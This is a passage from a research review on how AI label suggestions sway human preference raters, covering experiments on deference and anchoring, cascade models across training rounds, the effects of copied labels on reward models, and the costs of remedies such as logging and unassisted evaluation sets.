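The average person who saw the AI's suggestion after recording a first judgement gave it 0.49 times the weight of their own impression (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). If people knew that the AI was 75% accurate, this weight would be rational only for someone who was right 90% of the time. If they believed they were right 70% of the time, they were treating the AI as about 60% accurate. Rational people with badly mistaken beliefs could have produced these results. So could people who were reluctant to reverse a judgement they had just recorded, in which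 case the ratio understates how much the AI would have influenced someone who had not yet committed to an answer.

People varied widely around this average. About 46% gave their own impression much more weight than the AI, while about 20% gave the AI at least equal weight, which is enough to start a cascade immediately in the model. The remaining third did not fit clearly into either group. If preference raters divided in the same way, the developer might lose little accuracy. Suppose five raters with q = 0.7 each have a 20% chance of being someone who copies a suggestion that is right 75% of the time, and otherwise ignore it. Their majority is right 83.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% when nobody sees suggestions. The loss would be greater if the other raters were also partly swayed.

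The AI's verdict had as much influence as about 6.1 peer judgements when people saw it before making their first judgement, and about 3.5 when they saw it afterwards. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, since the order of two pieces of evidence shouldn't matter to a rational person. But the ratio could also be higher because peer judgements were less informative. When everyone sees the AI first, even their first impressions may depend on it, so a rational person should give peers' verdicts less weight. To separate these explanations, a study would need to show people the AI at different times without showing them one another's answers.

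### Beliefs before and after a suggestion

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw suggestions from an AI but not from peers. The participants, 377 US residents, looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw the AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. Their bonus depended on one randomly chosen estimate, which was equally likely to be a first or a final one, so they had a reason to take both seriously. About half received details of the AI's training and accuracy.

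Participants nearly always moved towards the AI's answer or stayed where they were, but how far they moved did not follow Bayes' rule. Under that rule, a 75% accurate suggestion should raise a 50% belief in the suggested answer to 75%, but a 5% belief only to 14%. On average, participants moved furthest when they had been confident and the AI contradicted them, and less when they had been unsure. When the AI agreed with them, they often did not move at all. After an "over 21" verdict, average updating stopped once the starting belief reached about 62%, although a 75% accurate verdict should have raised that belief to 83%.

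Participants acted as if the AI's answer were a statement to accept or reject. Someone who thinks a person is 70% likely to be over 21 already agrees that this is "more likely", and so sees no reason to change. In one model that Kovach and colleagues tested, people move part of the way from their own belief towards the closest belief that fits the AI's statement. This model has one parameter, and it predicted the average updates better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule with three parameters.

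The same pattern appeared whether or not participants knew the AI's accuracy. This suggests that knowing the accuracy isn't enough to make people update rationally, though the average size of the updates could still have differed between the groups. The pattern also weakens one test of rational deference, checking whether raters overrule suggestions mostly when they are confident. Kovach and colleagues' confident participants changed their beliefs the most when contradicted, but on average they still favoured their original answers more than other participants favoured theirs. In a preference dataset, such raters would also produce most of the overrides, even though they hadn't weighed the suggestions correctly.

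### Radiologists with an AI's second opinion

One might expect experts to weigh a tool's advice more carefully in their own field. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. They read cases with and without the patient's clinical history, and with and without an AI's probability for each condition. In one design, they read the same case in all four ways, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The study scored their answers against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

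The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Clinical history did improve average performance, so the radiologists could use extra information well when it came in a familiar form.

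Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors, based on their best-fitting model. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone cannot explain the result, because someone who gives good advice too little weight still gains from it. Treating the two sources as independent, however, can make an assisted reading worse.

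Suppose that a shadow on an X-ray makes disease 70% likely, and that a radiologist and an AI both base their estimates on that shadow alone. The probability of disease is still 70% after seeing both estimates. A radiologist who treats them as independent evidence would reach 84%, and one who gives the AI's estimate half weight would still reach 78%. If a preference rater and a model both respond to a reply's confident tone, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But when the two disagree and the model is more accurate, shared errors strengthen the case for deferring to it, so a rater who overlooks the overlap will defer too little.

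Other medical studies found far more deference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison had no unaided group, so the drop combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. But very experienced readers are unlikely to be wrong more than half the time without help, so the bad advice probably caused part of their drop.

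*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares clinicians' diagnoses with and without an AI prediction. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians made the right diagnosis 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time with its prediction. Clinicians who had used AI before did no better with it than those who had not.

These results are compatible with underweighting. Even if people give a suggestion less weight than its overall accuracy justifies, it will change many close decisions, including some where it is wrong. The format may also matter. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists saw probabilities, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw a single recommended category, which is easier to copy. A preference rater who sees "A is better" is more like Dratsch and colleagues' readers.

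### What the rival accounts predict

The explanations for why raters copy suggestions differ on how copying should change when the suggestion's accuracy, the pay, the time into the session or the display changes. The table assumes that raters know about each change, and that rational raters have already read both replies.

| What changes | Rational deference | Saving effort | Fatigue | Anchoring | Results so far |
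|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suggestion is more accurate | More copying, with a jump where α passes q | More copying, because reading gains less | Copying starts earlier in the session | No change | Early errors had no effect (Beck and colleagues); accuracy figures did not change the pattern of updates (Kovach and colleagues) |
| A correct label pays more | No change | Less copying, once the bonus covers the cost of reading | Slightly less copying | No change | Bonuses had no effect (Beck and colleagues); a larger bonus did not stop over-reliance (Jain and colleagues) |
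| The session goes on | No change while q is constant | No change while reading costs the same | More copying | No change | Translators edited at a steady rate (Zouhar and colleagues); no direct test on preference pairs |
| The suggestion comes after a first judgement | No change | Less copying, if the first judgement also counts for pay | Less copying, if raters can still read well | Less copying | The AI was worth 3.5 peer judgements instead of 6.1 (Lu and colleagues) |
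| The suggestion is more prominent | No change | More copying, if accepting it takes less work | More copying, for the same reason | More copying | Full agreement was highest with highlighted labels (Schroeder and colleagues) |

Fatigue and rational deference predict some of the same behaviour, because tiredness lowers q. Researchers can use time in the session to distinguish the two accounts only if they also measure how accurate the rater is without suggestions at that point.

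The results on pay and display order are the most informative. Jain and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that people over-rely on suggestions in fact-checking mainly to save effort. The effects of order and prominence favour anchoring, though each has another possible explanation. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it looks, because participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment may not have noticed the AI's early errors, and nobody in these studies saw a suggestion they knew to be worthless. Without that condition, researchers cannot tell whether raters respond weakly to evidence or are drawn to whatever is on the screen, regardless of its value as evidence.

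### An experiment on preference pairs

An experiment to separate these accounts would need to control what raters know and see. Researchers could use the two kinds of pairs suggested earlier for separating evidence from verdicts. In some pairs, the responses would be equally good except for one factual or coding error, placed in A or B at random, and in others they would differ only in style.

On the pairs with errors, each rater would see no suggestion, a suggestion for A or a suggestion for B. The researchers would generate suggestions that are right 50%, 60%, 75% or 90% of the time and tell raters the true figure, describing the 50% suggestions as coin tosses. A random half of the raters would record a first choice and their confidence before seeing the suggestion. Their pay would depend on either their first or their final choice, picked at random, as in Kovach and colleagues' experiment.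 The other half would see the suggestion together with the replies.

For raters who record a first choice, the researchers could then estimate

log-odds of choosing A = b + w(own) × x + w(sug) × s × ln(α/(1−α)) + d × s

Here x is the log-odds in favour of A implied by the rater's first choice and their confidence in it, with that confidence adjusted to match how often such choices are right. The suggestion s is +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 if there is none. The constant b accounts for any preference for whichever reply is shown as A, and another term could do the same for length, which avoids the problem that Conlon and colleagues found.

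If raters treat the suggestion as independent evidence and weigh it correctly, w(sug) equals w(own) and d is zero. If they underweight it, w(sug) is smaller than w(own). Anchoring makes d positive, and the coin-toss suggestions measure d directly. Because a real model may make the same errors as raters, researchers can draw suggestions at random instead, so that they are wrong no more often on pairs that fool people than on other pairs.

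Rational raters who are 70% sure of B and then see a suggestion for A would keep B if the suggestion is 60% accurate and switch if it is 75% or 90% accurate. Raters who give the suggestion half its proper weight would switch only at 90%. If raters instead choose A on 30% of such pairs without a suggestion, and a suggestion for A adds 0.5 to their log-odds of choosing A regardless of its accuracy, they would choose A on 41% of the pairs after seeing one, even when they know that it came from a coin toss.

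The equation doesn't apply to raters who record no first choice, but researchers can test these raters using the placement of the errors. Among those who see a suggestion for A, researchers can compare how often raters choose A when the error is in A and when it is in B. If the rates are the same, the labels don't reflect anything the raters could have noticed for themselves. Asking raters without warning at the end of some trials where the error was would show whether they had found it and deferred to the suggestion anyway, or had never looked.

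Pay would have to vary enough to change whether reading is worthwhile. In the earlier example, reading an assisted pair was worthwhile only if a correct label was worth at least $3.57 to the rater, so the researchers could offer $5 for a correct label on a few randomly chosen pairs and 5 cents on the others, and announce the amount before each pair. Raters who copy to save effort should read for longer and copy less on the $5 pairs. A bonus would make no sense on the style pairs, but suggestions chosen by coin toss would still reveal anchoring there.

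A test for fatigue should use sessions of several hours, with the pairs in random order. If fatigue causes the copying, raters' first choices should become less accurate over the session, and they should follow suggestions more often. If they copy more while their first choices stay accurate, habit or growing trust is a better explanation.

To detect a rise from 30% to 41% with 80% power, the anchoring test would need about 270 independent labels in each of its two conditions. The real number would be higher because labels from the same rater tend to be similar. If each rater gave 40 labels per condition, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the test would need about 800 labels per condition, or 20 raters.

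## What copied labels do to later models, and how to limit it

Developers who train on assisted labels today don't know why their raters agreed with the suggestions. The reason matters less for the next model than the choice itself, because a training dataset usually records only the final choice.

### What a copied label does to the reward

Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B. Unassisted labels split 60/40, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41. If raters then see a suggestion for A and their labels split 85/15, the gap grows to 1.73, more than four times as large, even though their preferences haven't changed.

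A shift that large would require about 62% of the raters to follow the suggestion whatever they thought, while the rest chose as before. If the same share copied a suggestion for B, B would get 77.5% of the labels, and the reward model would learn a gap of 1.24 in favour of the less popular reply.

The gap affects what the finished chatbot writes. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward model as a compressed record of human preferences, which reinforcement learning turns into behaviour. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a suitable bonus for varied output, the chatbot gives each reply as often as the preferences behind the labels imply. In the example, the chatbot would write replies like A 60% of the time after training on the unassisted labels and 85% of the time after training on the assisted ones. Halving the bonus would raise these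 figures to 69% and 97%.

Copying inflates the learned gap only if the suggestions consistently favour the same kind of reply. Erratic suggestions shrink the gap, which weakens the reward signal. Suppose A is the longer reply in every pair, and the model suggests it half of the time, for no reason that the reward model can detect. Longer replies then get 53.75% of the labels on average, and the learned gap falls to 0.15.

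### Reversed labels and a check that misses them

Wu, who ran the swapped-choice experiment, also measured how bad labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the real preference labels in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 training pairs, then trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average reward gap halved with 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

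Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs where it gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. That figure barely moved. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model lost 0.9 points of accuracy, yet it ranked 11% of the pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. (Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.)

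If 85% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, reversing one label in five at random lowers A's share of the labels to 71% and cuts the log-odds in its favour from 1.73 to 0.90. A still has the majority, so a reward model that scores A higher still correctly predicts which reply most people prefer.

The weaker signal mattered when Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. When half of the labels were reversed, the chosen replies scored no better than random picks on a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

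Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters probably also copy most on close pairs. But the comparison overstates the harm from copying, because Wu reversed every label in the close group, and a copied label is wrong only when the suggestion is wrong.

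Wu's reversals were also random, and the held-out test labels were the original ones. A project that shows suggestions may collect both its training and test labels with suggestions visible, and then measured accuracy can rise as the labels get worse. In the first example, a reward model that always prefers A agrees with 60% of unassisted labels and 85% of assisted ones. Testing against assisted labels also raised GPT-4's F1 score in Schroeder and colleagues' text-coding experiment.

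### A sequence made of training rounds

Raters can influence later raters even if they can't see one another's labels, because the labels train a model and new raters see that model's suggestions before they choose. Each round of training, rather than each rater, therefore acts like one person in the 1992 cascade model, in which people choose in turn and can see every earlier choice.

Suppose the same question, such as whether a certain coding pattern is an error, keeps coming up in new pairs. In the first round, five raters with q = 0.7 answer it without suggestions, and the model learns the majority view. That view is right 83.7% of the time, which is above the deference threshold, so five new raters who see the model's verdict in the second round rationally copy it. Their labels add no information, so the next model is no more accurate than the last. The same happens in the third round.

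The table follows one such question on which the first raters happened to split 3–2 for A, and the developer pools all the labels.

| Round | New labels (A–B) | All labels so far | Reward gap | Actual chance that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 0.41 | 70% |
| 2 | 5–0 | 8–2 | 1.39 | 70% |
| 3 | 5–0 | 13–2 | 1.87 | 70% |
| 4 | 5–0 | 18–2 | 2.20 | 70% |

If the raters in every round had worked without suggestions, a majority of the fifteen labels collected by the third round would be right for 95% of such questions, on average.

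New labels stop adding information once the model is as accurate as one rater. A model reaches that accuracy after learning from just one unassisted label per question. Pooling more labels before showing the first suggestion raises the accuracy at which the model stops improving, but it also gives later raters a better reason to copy.

Real projects would not get stuck so completely, because new kinds of question arrive in each round, some raters ignore suggestions, and others know enough to overrule them. But overrides become rarer as the model improves, so new information should arrive more slowly even where it never stops.

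### Retraining on what people choose

Published research on training loops mostly concerns a related case, where people choose among a model's outputs and the developer trains the next model on the chosen ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that repeating this pushes a model towards the outputs people like most, while the variation in reward between its outputs shrinks towards zero. The analysis assumes that people's tastes stay fixed.

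In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that people's tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Their formula for a single round also shows how copying could speed up the collapse. If people choose from a very large set of candidates, each round multiplies the odds of A-type to B-type outputs by e raised to the reward gap. Starting from equal shares, A passes 99% after twelve rounds if the gap is 0.41, but after three if it is 1.73, the gap that suggestions produced above.

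The experiments used simulated users. In the main experiment, an image generator made 10,000 pictures per round, the simulated users selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator on those. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cat pictures came to dominate instead. Changing how fast the users' tastes drifted made little difference, so repeated selection probably caused most of the shift.

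Using real pictures for 90% of each training batch prevented the collapse and kept all ten classes close to equal shares, whichever taste the users started with. The paper also proves that enough real data leads to a single stable outcome, but at this experiment's settings the proof applies only if fewer than one training picture in ten billion is synthetic. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the stability observed with 10% synthetic pictures.

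Evidence from real users is more limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. A feedback loop between users and models would produce such drops, but so could other changes that came with the releases. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) identifies the loop relevant to preference labelling, in which annotators delegate their work to AI models or are influenced by using them, but doesn't measure it.

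No published study appears to have followed assisted preference labels through several rounds of training. The sequence in the table above is a prediction from theory, and the image experiments show only that a related feedback loop can keep reinforcing itself.

### When nobody knows which choices came from an AI

A developer's labels may come from a mix of raters who read carefully and raters who secretly asked a chatbot. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, models this mixture in a queue of people who choose one after another. Some people each receive an independent private signal, and the rest all see the same AI signal. Everyone can see the earlier choices and knows how common AI users are, but not who they are.

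The shared signal makes runs of identical choices more likely, because AI users repeat one another. But rational people know this and give less weight to a run, so they may keep using their own signals for longer.

If the AI is less accurate than an independent signal, its users ignore their signal and follow the crowd sooner than other people do, and nobody else learns what the AI indicated. Wrong cascades are more common than in the 1992 model when more than half of the people use such an AI. When only a few use it and people break ties by flipping a coin, wrong cascades can become rarer, because doubt about each choice delays the cascade.

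A more accurate AI can also make a wrong cascade more likely. In Wang's example, independent signals are 70% accurate and one person in ten uses the AI. Suppose the first person chooses A. Everyone without the AI copies that choice, since it might have come from the AI. If an AI user then gets a signal favouring B, they choose B, and everyone can infer both the AI's signal and the first person's.

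At 84.5% accuracy, the AI's signal is exactly as strong as two people's independent signals. Suppose the AI favours B and the first person's signal favours A. If the AI is slightly less accurate than 84.5%, the remaining evidence for B is weaker than one person's signal, so the next independent person still acts on their own signal. If the AI is slightly more accurate, the remaining evidence is stronger than one person's signal and everybody copies the AI. The chance of a wrong cascade therefore jumps from 11.7% to 15.5% at this threshold, and it doesn't fall back to 11.7% until the AI is about 88% accurate. Above 84.5%, the crowd is wrong exactly when the AI is, no matter how few people use it.

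People in Wang's model see earlier choices, so it applies best to a reviewer reading a stack of labels, or to raters in later rounds whose suggestions come from an AI trained on the mixed labels. They also give less weight to a run of matching choices that might all come from one AI. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't make this adjustment, so a mixed dataset needs some record of where each label came from.

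### Wrong pairs and a usable ranking

Developers often care more about which outputs are best overall than about any one pair. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) studies people who take turns comparing pairs from a long list. Each person gets a private signal about one pair and sees only the earlier verdicts on that pair. Each pair then behaves like the 1992 model without coin flips, so at q = 0.7 a cascade settles on the correct order 84.5% of the time.

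A set of 100 items has 4,950 pairs, and about 770 of them would lock onto the wrong label. These errors partly average out in the ranking, because each item's position depends on 99 pairs. The best item should win about 84 of its comparisons and a middling one about 50, while chance typically moves either total by only 3 or 4. A shortlist of the top items is therefore easy to find. But the second-best item should win about 83, so locked pairs cannot reliably separate it from the best.

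Haddadan and Gao prove in general that an algorithm that chooses which pairs to show can find a shortlist containing the top items, using far fewer people than there are pairs. They also prove that with ordinary participants alone, no algorithm can reliably pick out an exact top few. But the proofs concern very long lists. At 70% accuracy, the guaranteed maximum length of the shortlist is over 800 billion items, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle but gives little information about a list of 100.

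The algorithm can recover the exact top few items if some participants are "stubborn", meaning that they report their own signal and ignore everyone else's verdict. In labelling, these are unassisted raters, and the algorithm uses them only on the shortlist. If each unassisted label is correct with probability q = 0.7, a majority vote of fifteen identifies the better item in a pair 95% of the time. Collecting fifteen labels for every pair takes 675 labels for a shortlist of ten, compared with 74,250 for 100 items.

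Mistakes in assisted labels are harder to average out than those in Haddadan and Gao's model, where each pair has its own early participants, so mistakes on different pairs are independent and tend to cancel out. A single suggesting model that favours long replies makes the same mistake on every pair with a long reply in it. Long replies then rise in the ranking, and comparing them with more replies doesn't bring them back down.

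### What each remedy costs

The table compares six ways to limit the damage. The costs are for a project that buys 10,000 labels and, as in the earlier example, pays $0.25 for the minute it takes to read a pair. The cost of any remedy that adds reading is an upper limit, because many assisted raters read the pair anyway.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
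| Log what each rater saw | Almost none | Relayed reports shown to language models (Huang and colleagues, below) | Changes nothing unless training uses the log |
| Count the model's vote once | Almost none, given a log | The arithmetic of independent votes | Needs some unassisted labels |
| Withhold suggestions on a random 10% of labels | Up to $250 | Real pictures in a training loop (Wei and colleagues) | Measures copying better than it prevents it |
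| Keep 1,000 unassisted labels for evaluation | About $250, and again at each renewal | Reversed preference labels (Wu) | Raters may consult a chatbot in secret |
| Label first, see the suggestion later | Up to $2,500 | News judgements (Lu and colleagues) | Raters may guess first and copy later, unless pay depends on both answers |
| Vary the suggesting model | Running more models | Simulations (Lu and colleagues) | Models share many errors |

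A log should include the model's name and version, its verdict and any score, when the rater saw them, and any answer the rater gave beforehand, because nobody can reconstruct these details later. But a model can be told where evidence came from and still count repeats as new, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They gave two small language models synthetic reports about a yes-or-no question, with the source of each report stated in the prompt. Some reports only repeated an earlier one. After ordinary training, eight repeats of the same evidence still moved the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds. Training that rewarded the models for ignoring repeats cut this drift by 89–91%, and the models still responded to new evidence. The study did not test reward models learning from raters, but a reward model that never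 receives the log has even less chance of discounting copies.

To use the log, a developer can add a term for the suggestion to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + d × s

Here s is +1 if the rater saw a suggestion for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither, and d is the average effect of a suggestion. In the opening example, d is 1.33 and the reward gap stays at its correct value of 0.41. The developer can then add the model's verdict back as a single vote if it is useful. The correction assumes that suggestions have the same effect on every pair. It also needs labels with s = 0, because if the model always suggests the better reply, the developer cannot separate the model's influence from the reply's quality. If every assisted rater copied, those labels contain no human information to recover.

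Developers can collect the missing unassisted labels by withholding the model's suggestions on some pairs. Those pairs have to be chosen at random, or they may differ from the rest for other reasons. A thousand unassisted labels, if independent, measure the unassisted split to within about three percentage points, which is enough to tell 60% from 85%. Withholding suggestions also passes some information from one round to the next, but slowly. In the earlier sequence, with one unassisted label in each later batch of five, it would take ten more rounds to reach the fifteen that give 95% accuracy, and the developer would have to count only the unassisted labels. In Wei and colleagues' simulations, even a batch with half real pictures left four classes below the researchers' 8% target.

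An evaluation set labelled without model suggestions keeps copied labels out of the check that failed in Wu's experiment. Wu could detect statistically when as few as 10% of labels were reversed, but only by training several models or comparing against labels known to be clean. Developers should also compare the share of raters the model predicts will choose each response with the share who do, because pairwise accuracy only measures whether the model favours the right one. A reward gap of 1.73 in favour of response A means the model predicts that 85% of people will choose it. If only 60% of unassisted raters do, the gap is too large even though the model favours the right response. Developers need to renew the set as the model's outputs change, and have its raters work where they can't paste the responses into a chatbot.

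Asking raters for a label before they see the model's suggestion costs more because the extra step applies to every pair. In the news data that Lu and colleagues analysed, seeing the AI's output second seemed to reduce its influence but did not remove it. The greater benefit is that the developer gets an unassisted label and an assisted one from the same person. Developers should train the reward model on the unassisted label for questions of taste, but the assisted label may be better where the suggestion helped the rater notice a factual error. On factual questions, showing evidence without a verdict could provide some of the same protection at lower cost.

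Using several models to make the suggestions can make the majority label more accurate, but the gain is limited because real models' errors are far from independent. If five raters copy five independent suggestions, each 75% accurate, their majority is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% if they all copy the same one. Lu and colleagues' simulations of news readers also favoured this remedy, with both weak and strong AIs. However, the errors of the two models in Shi and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.60, and at that level five models are worth about 1.5 independent votes. The developer could also collect those votes directly from the models, without paying raters to copy them.

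Separate models can grow more alike when they learn from each other's output. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analysed two models that each train partly on data from the other. When a single model trains on its own output, more human selection always brings it closer to what its users want. With two models, more selection for one can leave it further from what its users want, because the selection also changes the other model, whose output the first then trains on. Showing two raters opposite suggestions for the same pair of replies is still useful, because it shows the developer whether their labels depend on the replies or the suggestions.

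Developers who can afford more unassisted labels than they need for measurement don't have to spread the extra ones evenly. Haddadan and Gao's algorithm uses them on the finalists. Wei and colleagues chose real pictures to protect the rare classes that selection was squeezing out. This kept all four protected classes above 8% with real pictures making up only a third of each batch. Collecting those pictures cost 7% more than collecting the evenly mixed ones that had made up half of each batch and failed. For preference data, developers could similarly buy unassisted labels on the kinds of reply that a minority of users want and the suggesting model rarely favours. They can identify those kinds of reply only from labels that people gave without seeing the model's suggestions.
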